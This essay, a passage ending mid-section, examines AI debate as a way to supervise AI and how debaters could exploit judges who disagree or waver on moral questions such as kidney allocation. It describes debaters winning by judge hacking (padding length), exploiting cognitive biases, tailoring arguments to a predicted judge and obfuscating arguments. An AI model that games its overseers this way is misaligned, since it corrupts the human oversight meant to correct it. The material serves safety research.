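# How AI debaters can exploit judges who disagree or waver on questions of value

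## How AI debate works and what it expects of the judge

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for their supervisors to answer alone. Two AI systems, called debaters, argue for opposing answers, and a judge, usually a human, picks the winner. The verdict can be used to train the debaters, by rewarding the winner, or to decide what to do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. They reasoned that a person can often recognise a good answer without being able to produce one, but that the flaws in AI systems' answers will become too subtle for a person to spot. An equally capable opponent, rewarded for finding flaws, could point them out.

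Most experiments so far use questions with a known answer, such as a maths problem, the plot of a short story or the culprit in a detective puzzle. Moral questions are harder for debate to handle because people who agree on every fact still judge them differently, and the same person may judge them differently on another day. A debater that can predict who will be judging can then gain by choosing arguments that suit that judge, and the winning argument need not be the better one.

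### The game

In its simplest form the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. One side gains what the other loses, so each debater does best by maximising its own chance of winning.

The judge also needs a rule for picking the winner, and Irving and colleagues suggest choosing whoever "said the most useful true thing". In their version, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, while many later experiments assign opposing sides. Because human time is expensive, they propose training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. After training, the system can state its answer without a debate.

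In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used the game to train a model by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where an AI judge supplies the reward. The model solves a maths problem, then plays the opposing role and criticises the solution. A weaker model votes eight times on who is right, and each side's reward is its share of the votes. If six votes go to the solver, the solver receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

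The standard illustration is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when the losing side has no argument left that could change the judge's mind. It follows only one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. But if both debaters are good at foreseeing which arguments would win, that path is evidence about the rest of the tree, much as a single game of Go between strong players is evidence about who made the better moves.

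The hope is that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice gives a false count of the prime numbers below some huge number. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and at least one of those must be false too. Bob names the false half, Alice has to split it again, and so on until she is lying about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check without counting any primes.

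The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used an image classifier as the judge. The classifier correctly identified handwritten digits 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. When an honest debater and a lying one chose the pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. The liar had to announce its false digit in advance; without that rule, the honest side won 74.4% of the time.

### Consultancy, and how the hope has fared

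The usual comparison for debate is consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer to the judge. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their consultant defends the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. They meant this to represent a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, where a model can learn to sound truthful to raters who cannot check its claims. The judges answered questions about a story they had not read, seeing only the quotations that the experts chose to reveal. Humans played the experts, and judges were right 84% of the time in debate and 74% in consultancy.

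The causes of error also differed. In 52% of the consultancy errors, the consultant had obscured the evidence, which a more skilled consultant would presumably do better. In 46% of the debate errors, the honest debater had made a mistake, which a more skilled debater should avoid. But when GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the gap between debate and consultancy disappeared.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy. But a consultant forced to defend falsehoods is an easier baseline for debate to beat, so in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the consultant argue for whatever answer it had produced. On code and logic problems, adding a critic still improved the verdicts of weaker AI judges in three of five pairings of models. It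 made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Recent evidence on human judges is fairly encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people, designed so that about half began with a mistaken belief about an unfamiliar technology. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged.

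The claim about lying has weaker support. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) took debates about detective stories and rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for instance by adding jargon, padding or fallacies. The rewritten side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. Across 369 human judges, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side on average. This is the effect of selected tricks, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge, but training a debater to win would select for tricks in much the same way.

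In early runs by Kenton and colleagues without a word limit, the critic's output grew longer and longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Researchers call this judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's weaknesses rather than by giving better reasons. With a limit of up to 150 words, the judge stayed reliable for much longer than when a single model trained against it without a critic.

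In every one of these experiments, somebody could look up the right answer and say that the judge had got it wrong.

### Value disputes

A value dispute offers no such check. People can agree on the relevant facts and still disagree, because they weigh values differently.

Suppose a kidney becomes available, two patients match it, and the question is who should get it. The transplant would give patient A about 15 more years of life and patient B about 8. Patient A has waited one year and patient B six. These are factual matters, and a debate about them can work as intended. If one debater exaggerates the 15 years, the other can point to the diagnosis or survival statistics that contradict the claim.

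Deciding what to do with the numbers is the evaluative part. OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution*, a white paper from the US organ transplant network, distinguishes utility, meaning the greatest net benefit to the community, from equity, meaning a fair pattern in how benefits fall. Here the two favor different patients, because A would gain seven more years of life than B, but B has waited five years longer. Suppose a judge treats each year of waiting as worth v years of added life. That judge should pick A if 7 is greater than 5v, which means v is below 1.4, and B if v is above 1.4. No medical record contains v, so two judges, one with a v of 1 and the other with a v of 2, can accept every factual claim in the debate, do the arithmetic correctly, and still give the kidney to different people.

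A debater might still persuade the second judge to revise a v of 2 by showing that it leads to a verdict the judge finds hard to accept in another case. But such revisions won't necessarily lead the two judges to the same v.

The vacation example makes this difficulty easy to miss. It is also a question of value, but the judge is the one taking the trip, so the judge's own preferences settle what counts as a good answer. In the kidney debate, the judge is neither of the patients.

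### What the founding papers ask of the judge

Irving and colleagues don't require the judge to know the answer, but the judge must give up a prior belief when the better argument goes against it. They cite evidence that people tend to rate arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. The judge must also check individual reasoning steps that contain unfamiliar terms, and may have to follow a long debate a few statements at a time. The judge should reward a debater for admitting ignorance only when the debater can defend the admission, since otherwise a debater could win every debate by claiming that nobody can know.

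The judge should rule against a debater for a single exposed flaw, which is odd by the standards of ordinary argument. If Bob makes one moving point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge should rule against Bob even though the moving point still stands. Without this rule, a short debate could not stand in for the whole tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues concede that judges may find the rule unintuitive.

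"AI Safety via Debate" acknowledges that people may not be good enough judges. It suggests that debate works above some threshold of judging ability, and that whether humans meet this threshold is an empirical question. If they don't, it proposes taking majority votes, giving better judges more weight, changing the instructions, or having judges practice. The paper's theorems assume a judge who has limited time but never errs, so they cannot show whether humans judge well enough.

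The paper offers less on morality. It asks whether debate could move people away from "initially wrong moral sentiments", and it leaves experiments on moral questions with biased judges to future work. The accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), calls for the same tests and adds that humans may be poor judges who believe whatever they want. Both texts treat the moral problem as one of bias, where the judge starts out wrong and the debate has to correct the judge. That describes a racist judge well enough, but it is much less clear that it describes either judge in the kidney case.

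Calling a judge wrong about values requires some account of what being right would be. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) defines the right answer as the one a person would give if someone pointed out their biases in a way that helped them avoid those biases, and they then had all the knowledge in the world and unlimited time to think. Irving and Askell call this reflective equilibrium.

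Philosophers use the term "reflective equilibrium" a little differently. In John Rawls's method, as *Justice After Identity* (2026) describes it, a person adjusts particular judgements, general principles and background theories against one another. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) likewise treats the result as open to revision in light of new experience. Irving and Askell mean something closer to an endpoint, which a reasoner without the usual human limits would reach. They don't rely on the idea heavily, and they doubt that it is well defined for real people.

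Debate, on this view, is a practical attempt to get closer to what the judge would say after reflection. Whether it succeeds depends on the judge, because debate amplifies the judge's existing tendencies. It improves the judgment of a biased judge who drops the bias once a debater exposes it, but worsens the judgment of one who is happy to hear the bias confirmed, because debaters then win by confirming it. Irving and Askell guess that debate helps only judges above some threshold of ability, though they call this only an intuition and allow that the threshold could vary widely from question to question.

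Two other parts of their approach matter more for value disputes. They focus mainly on aligning AI with one person's values, because this is hard enough already. They also expect individuals and cultures to still disagree about what is good or bad even at reflective equilibrium. In such cases, they suggest, an AI system could choose an action that is reasonable whoever is right, or else do nothing.

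This leaves a gap in the amplifier picture, which ranks judges on a single scale from weak to strong. If two strong judges heard the kidney debate and it worked as its proponents hope, each might move closer to his or her own considered view without moving closer to the other judge. A developer who trained on their verdicts would then be rewarding opposite answers to the same question.

### Leaving values out

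*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for an AI agent doing research inside an AI company. It covers only conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and development, and excludes questions that involve value judgements. The argument requires human judges, or a model simulating them, to reward correct answers reliably enough. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training, so they worry about systematic errors. They think moral and emotional bias is probably less common in AI research than elsewhere, but even in this domain they expect good human input to be one of the hardest things to get.

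The restriction seems sensible for a first attempt, but it may be hard to keep to. The system is meant, among other things, to help developers prioritise research directions, and priorities depend partly on what one thinks is important. Irving and Askell had already warned that facts and values are too entangled to separate cleanly when building a model. Even the kidney example counted years of life but not their quality, which is a value choice. Kenton and colleagues also list subjective value judgements and tradeoffs, which the restriction excludes, among the tasks where methods like debate are most needed, because no answer key exists for them.

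Buhl and colleagues mention in passing that the human judgement in their scheme could be averaged or sampled from several judges. This is a good way to reduce noise when the judges are all estimating the same fact. But when they disagree on a question of value, such as who should get a kidney, a sample's verdict depends on which judges it happens to include.

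## Bias, disagreement and noise in moral verdicts

Suppose a developer shows the kidney debate to 100 judges and 60 pick patient B. Several things could explain this result. Some judges may consistently care more about waiting time than others do. Some may have been undecided and would have answered differently the next day. All 100 may also share a bias, such as a preference for longer speeches, that shifted the total without causing any disagreement.

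Judges have a systematic bias when they err in the same direction. Heterogeneous judges differ from one another in stable ways, and a stochastic judge may give different verdicts on the same debate on different occasions. Any real group of judges probably shows all three to some degree, and a single round of verdicts mixes their effects.

### Taking an error apart

The best-known way to separate them comes from *Noise* (2021), a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein about variation in professional judgement. They treat judgement as a kind of measurement, with the human mind as the instrument. Bias is the average of the errors and noise is their variability, as Kahneman explains in Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, and the two combine in one formula:

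mean squared error = bias² + noise²

One factual question in the kidney case is how many more years a transplant would give patient A. If the true answer is 15 and three doctors estimate 10, 12 and 14, their errors are −5, −3 and −1, so the mean squared error is (25 + 9 + 1)/3, or about 11.7. The average estimate is 12, which is 3 too low, so bias² is 9. The estimates differ from that average by 2, 0 and 2, so noise² is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.7. A hospital that uses the average estimate removes the noise, but its squared error is still 9 because the bias remains.

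Adding more judges reduces error only to the extent that their errors are independent. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives the formula. If judges' personal leanings have variance σ², and any two judges' leanings have correlation ρ, then the average leaning of k judges has variance σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k], which never falls below ρσ² however large k becomes. If twelve judges have such similar training that ρ is 0.9, averaging their verdicts reduces the variance from leanings only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would. Meanwhile, the standard deviation of the random part falls to 29% of one judge's, so the panel looks much more reliable than a single judge but is almost as slanted.

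Noise has parts of its own, which Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, illustrate with cancer doctors outlining tumours on scans. Level noise is a consistent difference between judges, as when one doctor draws larger outlines than a colleague on every scan. Pattern noise is a difference in how judges respond to particular cases, as when the two doctors part ways only over certain kinds of tumour. The squares add up again:

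system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Pattern noise consists of occasion noise, which comes from passing influences such as fatigue or time pressure, and stable pattern noise, which comes from a judge's lasting reactions to particular kinds of case.

The two kidney judges show how this works for values. Each judge's score for a patient is the years of life gained plus v times the years waited.

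| | Patient A | Patient B | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with v = 1 | 16 | 14 | 15 |
| Judge with v = 2 | 17 | 20 | 18.5 |

The scores for patient A each lie 0.5 from their average, and the scores for patient B each lie 3 from theirs, so system noise² is (0.25 + 9)/2, or about 4.6. Two thirds of this is level noise, because the second judge's scores are higher overall. The other third is pattern noise, because the second judge's extra concern for waiting raises patient B's score by more than patient A's.

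In a debate, though, only the smaller part matters, because the judge has to pick one patient and a habit of scoring everyone generously raises both scores alike. The verdict depends on the gap between the two scores, which favours A by 2 for the first judge and B by 3 for the second. Differences in values will therefore show up in debates mostly as stable pattern noise. The exception is a series of questions of the same form, such as whether to permit some treatment, where a strict judge can refuse permission every time.

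If the first judge's v drifted between 1 and 1.5 from day to day, the verdict would flip whenever v crossed 1.4, and that would be occasion noise.

Writers define "bias" and "noise" differently. Arbuzov calls any lasting tendency in a judge a bias, even one peculiar to that person, and uses "noise" only for occasion noise. Arbuzov would therefore call the second judge's concern for people who have waited a bias, while Kahneman would call it noise. Neither term fairly describes a moral view that somebody has thought about.

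### What remains without a right answer

Calculating mean squared error or bias requires a true value to compare verdicts with. In a passage that appears in Hai-Jew's *Book review* (2023), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein write that the error equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments", because the idea of error is so much harder to apply there. Noise can still be measured, because that takes only several judgements of the same problem. The two kidney judges' noise, for example, could be calculated even though neither had a correct score to aim at.

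That number may not count as noise, which Wahid and colleagues define as unwanted variability in judgements that should ideally be identical. In an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman associates noise especially with people who are "supposed to be interchangeable", for instance within an organisation. Two underwriters at one insurance company fit that description, and a customer can reasonably complain if the premium depends on which of them handled the file. It is much less obvious that two members of the public should be interchangeable when they weigh years of life against years of waiting.

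Occasion noise is easier to condemn. If a judge picks patient A on Monday and patient B on Thursday with nothing changed, at least one of the verdicts seems to misrepresent what the judge thinks. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) raise the possibility that the judge is indifferent, in which case either choice is consistent with the judge's view. But they add that the choice still matters to the patients.

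How to interpret bias about values depends on the kind of disagreement involved. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes two kinds that are easily confused. When Carla wants to go skiing on a shared holiday and Dan wants to go snorkelling, they have a preference disagreement, and neither is mistaken. Emma and Fred disagree about whether they have a duty to give their holiday money to charity, and Robinson assumes that this question has a correct answer. If kidney allocation is a matter of preference, judges who all agree about it can't all be wrong, but if it is like the charity case, they can be, and no amount of polling would reveal the error.

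Robinson thinks it is unclear how to handle the second sort of disagreement. A decision-maker could treat people's views as evidence of the moral truth, as one would in a factual dispute. They could also treat the views as competing claims and look for a fair compromise, or apply a moral principle and largely ignore people's views. Averaging judges' verdicts could reduce error under the first approach, but its only merit under the second would be fairness.

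Some biases are detectable even when nobody knows which debater should have won. If the verdict repeatedly changes when the debaters swap places, speaking order affects it. Averaging over both orders cancels this effect but, as Arbuzov notes, doesn't correct for a judge who favours the longer speech, because the speech is just as long in either position.

### Two populations that look the same

Judges who disagree with one another and judges who waver can produce identical results. In one hypothetical large population, 60% of judges always answer yes to a moral question and 40% always answer no. In another, every judge answers yes 60% of the time, at random. A sample of a hundred judges from either population, each asked once, will give 60 yeses on average. The probability of any given count, such as 55 or 65, is also the same for both populations, so a larger sample doesn't help tell them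 apart.

Asking the same judges a second time helps tell the two populations apart. In the first, everyone repeats their first answer. In the second, the two answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. Most real populations will fall between these two. If each judge has a personal probability p of saying yes, and p averages 0.6 with variance V across judges, then two independent answers from one judge match with probability 0.52 + 2V. V is zero when all judges are alike and reaches its maximum of 0.24 when every p is either 0 or 1, which makes the match rate 100%.

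The difference determines whether a debater benefits from knowing who is judging. Suppose the debater may choose its side and the verdict depends only on the judge's tendency. A debater that knows nothing about the judge should argue for yes, and will win 60% of the time in either population. In the first population, a debater that knows the judge can take the side this judge always favours and win every time. In the second, knowing the judge doesn't help, because every judge has the same 60% chance of saying yes. This assumes that the randomness is unpredictable. If judges' answers vary with tiredness, knowing the time of day helps even when knowing the judge doesn't.

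### Asking the same people again

Boerstler and colleagues ran a similar test on people. They showed participants pairs of fictional kidney patients and asked which one should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs, and participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared once in every session of the first study and twice in every session of the second. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features to make the repeats harder to recognise. They analysed responses from 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

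In the second study, three of the repeated pairs were designed to be controversial, and choices on them split 63 to 37, 53 to 47 and 72 to 28. Yet on average each person gave their own more common answer 86% to 88% of the time. If everyone had answered the second of these pairs at random with the same 53 to 47 odds, that figure would have been only about 60%. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that stable differences between people account for a little over half of the variance in these verdicts, and people's departures from their own usual answers account for the rest.

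On the 53:47 pair, a debater that could choose its side but knew nothing about the judge would have picked the winning side about 53% of the time. One that knew each person's usual answer would have done so about 86% of the time. These people heard no debate, so the figures describe only a debater's chances before it makes any argument.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the instability. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice in a window, and on the repeated pairs they went back to change their choice less than 2% of the time. On the controversial pairs, they took longer to give answers that differed from their usual choice. They also wavered more when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority.

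Another of the team's analyses makes people look less consistent. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session and used it to predict that person's choice for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6% of pairs, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of different people. This comparison understates self-agreement, because the models of different people used data from all of each person's sessions, while the same-person models used one session each. Even when the researchers generated choices from a perfectly consistent rule, single-session models agreed on only 88.6% of pairs.

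Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (*Moral Change or Noise?*, 2025) ran a larger version with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They changed their answers least often when one patient was better on seven of the eight features. More than 1,400 people had started the study, so those who stayed and passed the attention checks may be more careful than most.

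People also varied a lot in how steady they were, which affects how well anyone can predict them. Keswani and colleagues trained AI models on individual participants' choices and tested the models on choices held back from training. With one common type of model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules both shifted a lot than for people who were steady in both.

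Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found comparable instability with sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice some people to save others. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren (2022) reports that participants rated how far the person in each dilemma should or should not act, then rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. The correlation between the two rounds was 0.66. On average, 49% of ratings changed, and in 14% of cases the participant made a judgement in one round that they did not make in the other. The dilemmas are designed to be hard, but other moral questionnaires have similar retest correlations.

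Single verdicts vary more than people's general outlooks. In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017), 122 adults answered two surveys and kept their relative standing on utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results. In two further samples, of 130 and 327 people, each participant made 32 judgements across eight contexts known to make answers more or less utilitarian. People again kept their relative standing, and their combined judgements were almost perfectly consistent. Averaging should have this effect, because occasion noise cancels out over many verdicts and the stable part remains. Someone who has seen dozens of a judge's verdicts may therefore know the judge's outlook very well and still be unable to predict the judge's ruling on a close case.

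Studies of framing, the effect of wording or presentation on an answer, have the same problem as the 60% example. Researchers usually give each wording to a different group. If 60% say yes to the first wording and 50% to the second, the share of people whose answer depends on the wording could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, because people who would switch in opposite directions cancel out. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that comparing groups cannot by itself accurately estimate the size of these effects. They instead tested the same people under different framings.

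### Disagreements that outlast the facts

Everyone in the kidney studies had the same description of the patients, and since the patients were fictional, there was nothing more to find out about them. People agreed when nearly every consideration favored one patient, but split when they had to trade one consideration against another. In one pair from Boerstler and colleagues' second study, patient A would gain 20 years to B's 5, had waited longer and had two elderly dependents to B's none, while B would be able to work more hours. Over 99% of choices went to A. In the 53:47 pair, one patient would gain 20 years instead of 10 and could work twice as many hours, while the other had waited longer, had an elderly dependent and was underweight rather than obese.

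Some of the remaining disagreement may be factual. The descriptions gave a patient's weight without explaining how it affected the transplant, so participants could have made different assumptions. But unstated factual beliefs seem unlikely to explain all of a near-even split between people who mostly stick to their own answers.

These participants didn't argue with one another, and discussion might have narrowed the gap. Debate corrected many mistaken beliefs about technology in Carro and colleagues' experiments, but moral views are probably harder to shift. Luttrell and Togans (2020), in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time*, write that people tend to keep an attitude when it is directly challenged if they see a moral basis for it. If this is true on both sides of a value dispute, argument should bring the two sides together on the facts more easily than on the values. Rehren's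 account offers weaker support, because only a small share of the changes came from participants who said they had changed their mind after more thought or after talking with others. Neither finding comes from a structured debate between people with opposing values, so the evidence that value disputes would persist through one is indirect.

Reflection can also change people's moral verdicts without reducing their disagreement. According to PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski found that thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms. If everyone shifts equally in the same direction, the average verdict changes but people disagree as much as before.

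### Changing one's mind for a good reason

The judge with a v of 2 gives the kidney to patient B. Before seeing the same debate again, the judge happens to think about a different pair of patients. One has waited 11 years and would gain one year of life, and the other has just joined the list and would gain 20. With a v of 2, the first patient wins 23 to 20. The judge finds this hard to accept and, after some thought, lowers v to 1.2. When the judge sees the original debate again, B's five extra years of waiting count for only six years of life, less than the seven extra years A would gain, so the judge picks A.

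If a judge changes their verdict on a debate for a good reason, the change would look like occasion noise in a retest. Averaging the two verdicts would be a mistake, because the judge has a reason to prefer the second. The decomposition can't separate such a change from noise because it sorts verdicts only by how they vary.

A longer record helps distinguish considered changes from noise. A considered change should last and spread to other cases, since a v of 1.2 affects every comparison that involves waiting time. A change caused by a bad night's sleep shouldn't last or spread. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked their participants a third time and found that changes between the first two rounds did not tend to persist. Scores on tests of reflective and open-minded thinking also didn't predict who changed their ratings, so good reasons probably explain few of the changes in their data.

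Keswani and colleagues are less willing to dismiss such changes. They conclude that instability is not just random, because in their data it was higher for difficult pairs, for people who considered more features and for people who deliberated longer. The link with difficulty is weak support for this, because a judge whose v drifted at random would also change verdicts mostly in close cases, the only ones where a small drift can alter the result.

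Keswani and colleagues also found that participants with steadier answers came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, but this finding is harder to interpret. The participants may have been getting tired, in which case a developer should probably prefer their earlier choices, or they may have been working out what they cared about, in which case the developer should follow the later ones. The paper concludes that researchers can't tell which explanation is true of a given person from a record of choices alone, even over many sessions, and that they need to collect people's reasons as well.

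The reasons people give for a judgement are useful evidence, but Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein observe, in another passage that Hai-Jew quotes, that people pressed to explain a judgement will usually defend it with arguments they find convincing. A debater can supply those arguments. If a debater had brought up the patient who waited eleven years, it might have been offering a fair test of the judge's principle, or it might have searched thousands of extreme cases for the one most likely to unsettle this judge. Either way, the judge's new view could last, fit with the judge's other verdicts and come with a sincere explanation.

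## Why proofs about debate do not carry over to moral questions

Researchers have proved that, under stated conditions, an honest debater can win no matter what its opponent does. These theorems matter because experiments can only test today's systems, while debate is meant for systems far more capable than their judges. But the proofs replace the judge with an oracle, which in computer science is a black box that answers a question in a single step, so they don't model a person weighing years of life against years of waiting.

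### The judge as an oracle

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) starts with tasks that people could check if they had unlimited patience. One example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. A researcher writes a plan in plain English to find the studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, and then run the statistics. The plan serves as a computer program, and it queries the oracle wherever it needs a human judgement, such as deciding which flaws are "clear". A large review might need thousands of these judgements, too many for people to make.

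In the simplest version, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Debater A writes out every step of the plan, including predictions of what a human would say. Debater B points to one step that it claims is wrong, and a human checks only that step. If A's conclusion is wrong, there must be a wrong step for B to find. The honest debater does little more work than it would take to carry out the plan, and the amount of human checking stays the same however long the plan is.

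In this theory, a correct answer is whatever the plan would produce if humans answered every question in it. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the aim is to give the AI the same training incentives as unlimited human judgement would. So the theorem shows that debate can reproduce human judgement without humans having to answer every question, whether or not that judgement is good.

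People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the main theorem uses a stochastic oracle, which answers yes to each question with some fixed probability. Its answers are independent, even when a question is repeated. Debater A claims that the plan would output yes at least two thirds of the time, B disputes this, and they go through the plan one step at a time.

1. A states the probability that the answer at this step is yes.
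2. A and B each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and keep the fractional part, so neither side controls the result.
3. If the result is no higher than A's stated probability, the answer at this step is yes. Otherwise it is no.
4. B can accept this and move on, or stop the debate and challenge A's probability.
5. After a challenge, the judge's side puts that one question to the oracle many times. A loses if the share of yes answers is too far from the stated probability, and wins otherwise.
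6. If B never makes a challenge, the answer at the last step decides the debate.

Suppose A leaves a caffeine study out of the review and says there is a 3/4 chance that a human would find a clear flaw in it. If B challenges this estimate, human raters look at the study, and A wins if close to three quarters of them find a clear flaw.

A's probabilities can all be slightly off without any of them being far enough off for B to win a challenge, and these small errors can add up over a long plan. Suppose a plan has 100 steps and outputs yes only if every answer is yes. It outputs yes about 90% of the time if each answer is yes 99.9% of the time, but only about 37% of the time if each answer is yes 99% of the time, so a shift of less than one percentage point per step reverses the likely outcome.

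Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the plan to satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much the output can change when the oracle changes. For an oracle O, any other oracle O′ and some constant K:

change in P(plan outputs yes) < K × largest change in P(yes) on any one question

In the 100-step plan, a shift of 0.9 points moved the output by 54 points, so K must be about 60 or more. The number of human answers needed to settle a challenge grows with K². Even when K is 1, the published protocol tests A's probability to within 1 part in 600 and requires about 20 million samples. That is impractical, but the point of the theorem is that the number doesn't depend on the length of the plan. If the condition holds, the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome can bring that as close to 100% as desired.

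### An oracle that is sometimes wrong

Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when the oracle answers some questions wrongly. Irving proposed a way to handle this in a 2025 post for UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. In Irving's model, a person asked a question x returns a distribution over answers, H(x), so answers can still vary at random. The person can also be wrong, but on at most a fraction ε of questions, and nobody knows which.

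To guard against these errors, Irving lets one debater change some of the human's answers. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may choose a set of questions, up to a fraction ε of the total, and whenever the human is asked one of them, he can replace the answer with anything he likes. If Alice still wins, her case can't have depended on a small set of mistaken answers. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her statement survives errors on any such set.

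This is a demanding standard. One reader of the post worried that Bob could often overwrite every answer relevant to Alice's statement, because those would be a tiny fraction of the answers to all possible questions.

The size of ε also depends on which questions one counts. Irving distinguishes the questions that people normally face from those that trained debaters ask them. People might be wrong about only one ordinary question in a thousand, but if debaters learn to steer every debate towards such questions, the judge will be wrong nearly every time. Researchers can see which questions trained debaters ask, but would still have to assume that people are rarely wrong about them.

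It is also unclear how to measure ε without an answer key. The comments under the post include two suggestions. For some questions, researchers can check answers against those of a larger team with more time and expertise, which will be more accurate. Where that isn't possible, a developer could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little. That would keep the system useful, but it gives no evidence about how often people are wrong.

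### Arguments that survive small changes

More recent protocols also exclude fragile arguments, partly to deal with "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater breaks a claim into so many parts that nobody can find the false one. Suppose Alice says that a huge number is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can learn from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but finding the interval with the factor may be practically impossible.

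*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes Bob's task from finding the false part to stating how likely each part is to be true. Alice must then pick a part where she thinks his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part until it reaches a question for the human. If neither of them can locate the flaw, Bob can put a little doubt on every part, and Alice can't show that any of his probabilities is far off.

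Bob could do the same to a sound argument, so an honest Alice needs one that is stable. An argument is stable if changing the probability of each part by less than some amount δ changes the probability of the conclusion by less than ρδ, where ρ is below 1. The main theorem sets ρ at 1/2, so if δ is 10 percentage points, Bob can be off by almost 10 points on every part and still move the conclusion by less than 5. Without stability, an honest Alice may be unable to win with a true claim, but an honest Bob can still beat false claims on average. One way to make an argument stable is to support each part with many pieces of evidence and combine them by vote. This works only if the pieces are independent, which the protocol doesn't check.

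In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) made the requirement a rule, under which Alice loses at once if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts. Suppose she argues that most of 100 published papers support some claim, and says that 67 do. If most of them don't, she must have misreported at least 17 of her 67, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding an error by checking one of the 67 at random. If she had said 51, a single misreported paper could make her conclusion false, and Bob might have to check all 51 to find it. Under this rule, honesty is each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better while treating human judgement as a black box.

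Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied the more basic question of when the winning answer will be the true one. Their model gives every answer a distance from the truth, and a debate promotes truth if optimal play always leads to an answer at distance zero. In one simple case, each argument reveals one fact, the judge updates perfectly on it, and each debater can reveal N facts. The debate promotes truth if the correct answer depends on N facts, because either side can reveal all of them, but if it depends on N + 1, the winning answer can be as wrong as possible.

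Kovařík and Carey also describe questions that make debate go badly. To show that a claim with ten conditions is true, a debater has to establish all ten, while the opponent only has to avoid helping. On other questions, each new fact reverses the judge's opinion, so whoever speaks last wins. A debater can also stall by raising problems that have good answers but take a long time to resolve. Kovařík and Carey suggest swapping the speaking order as a test. If this changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from promoting truth. They leave biased judges to future work.

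This theory does not allow for two judges who disagree and are both right. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little the judge needs to read of a debate about a fixed function, which has one correct output for each input. The last round of Li and colleagues' protocol compares Alice's answer with the oracle's.

### From caffeine to kidneys

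The case for relying on these theorems can be written as an argument with four premises.

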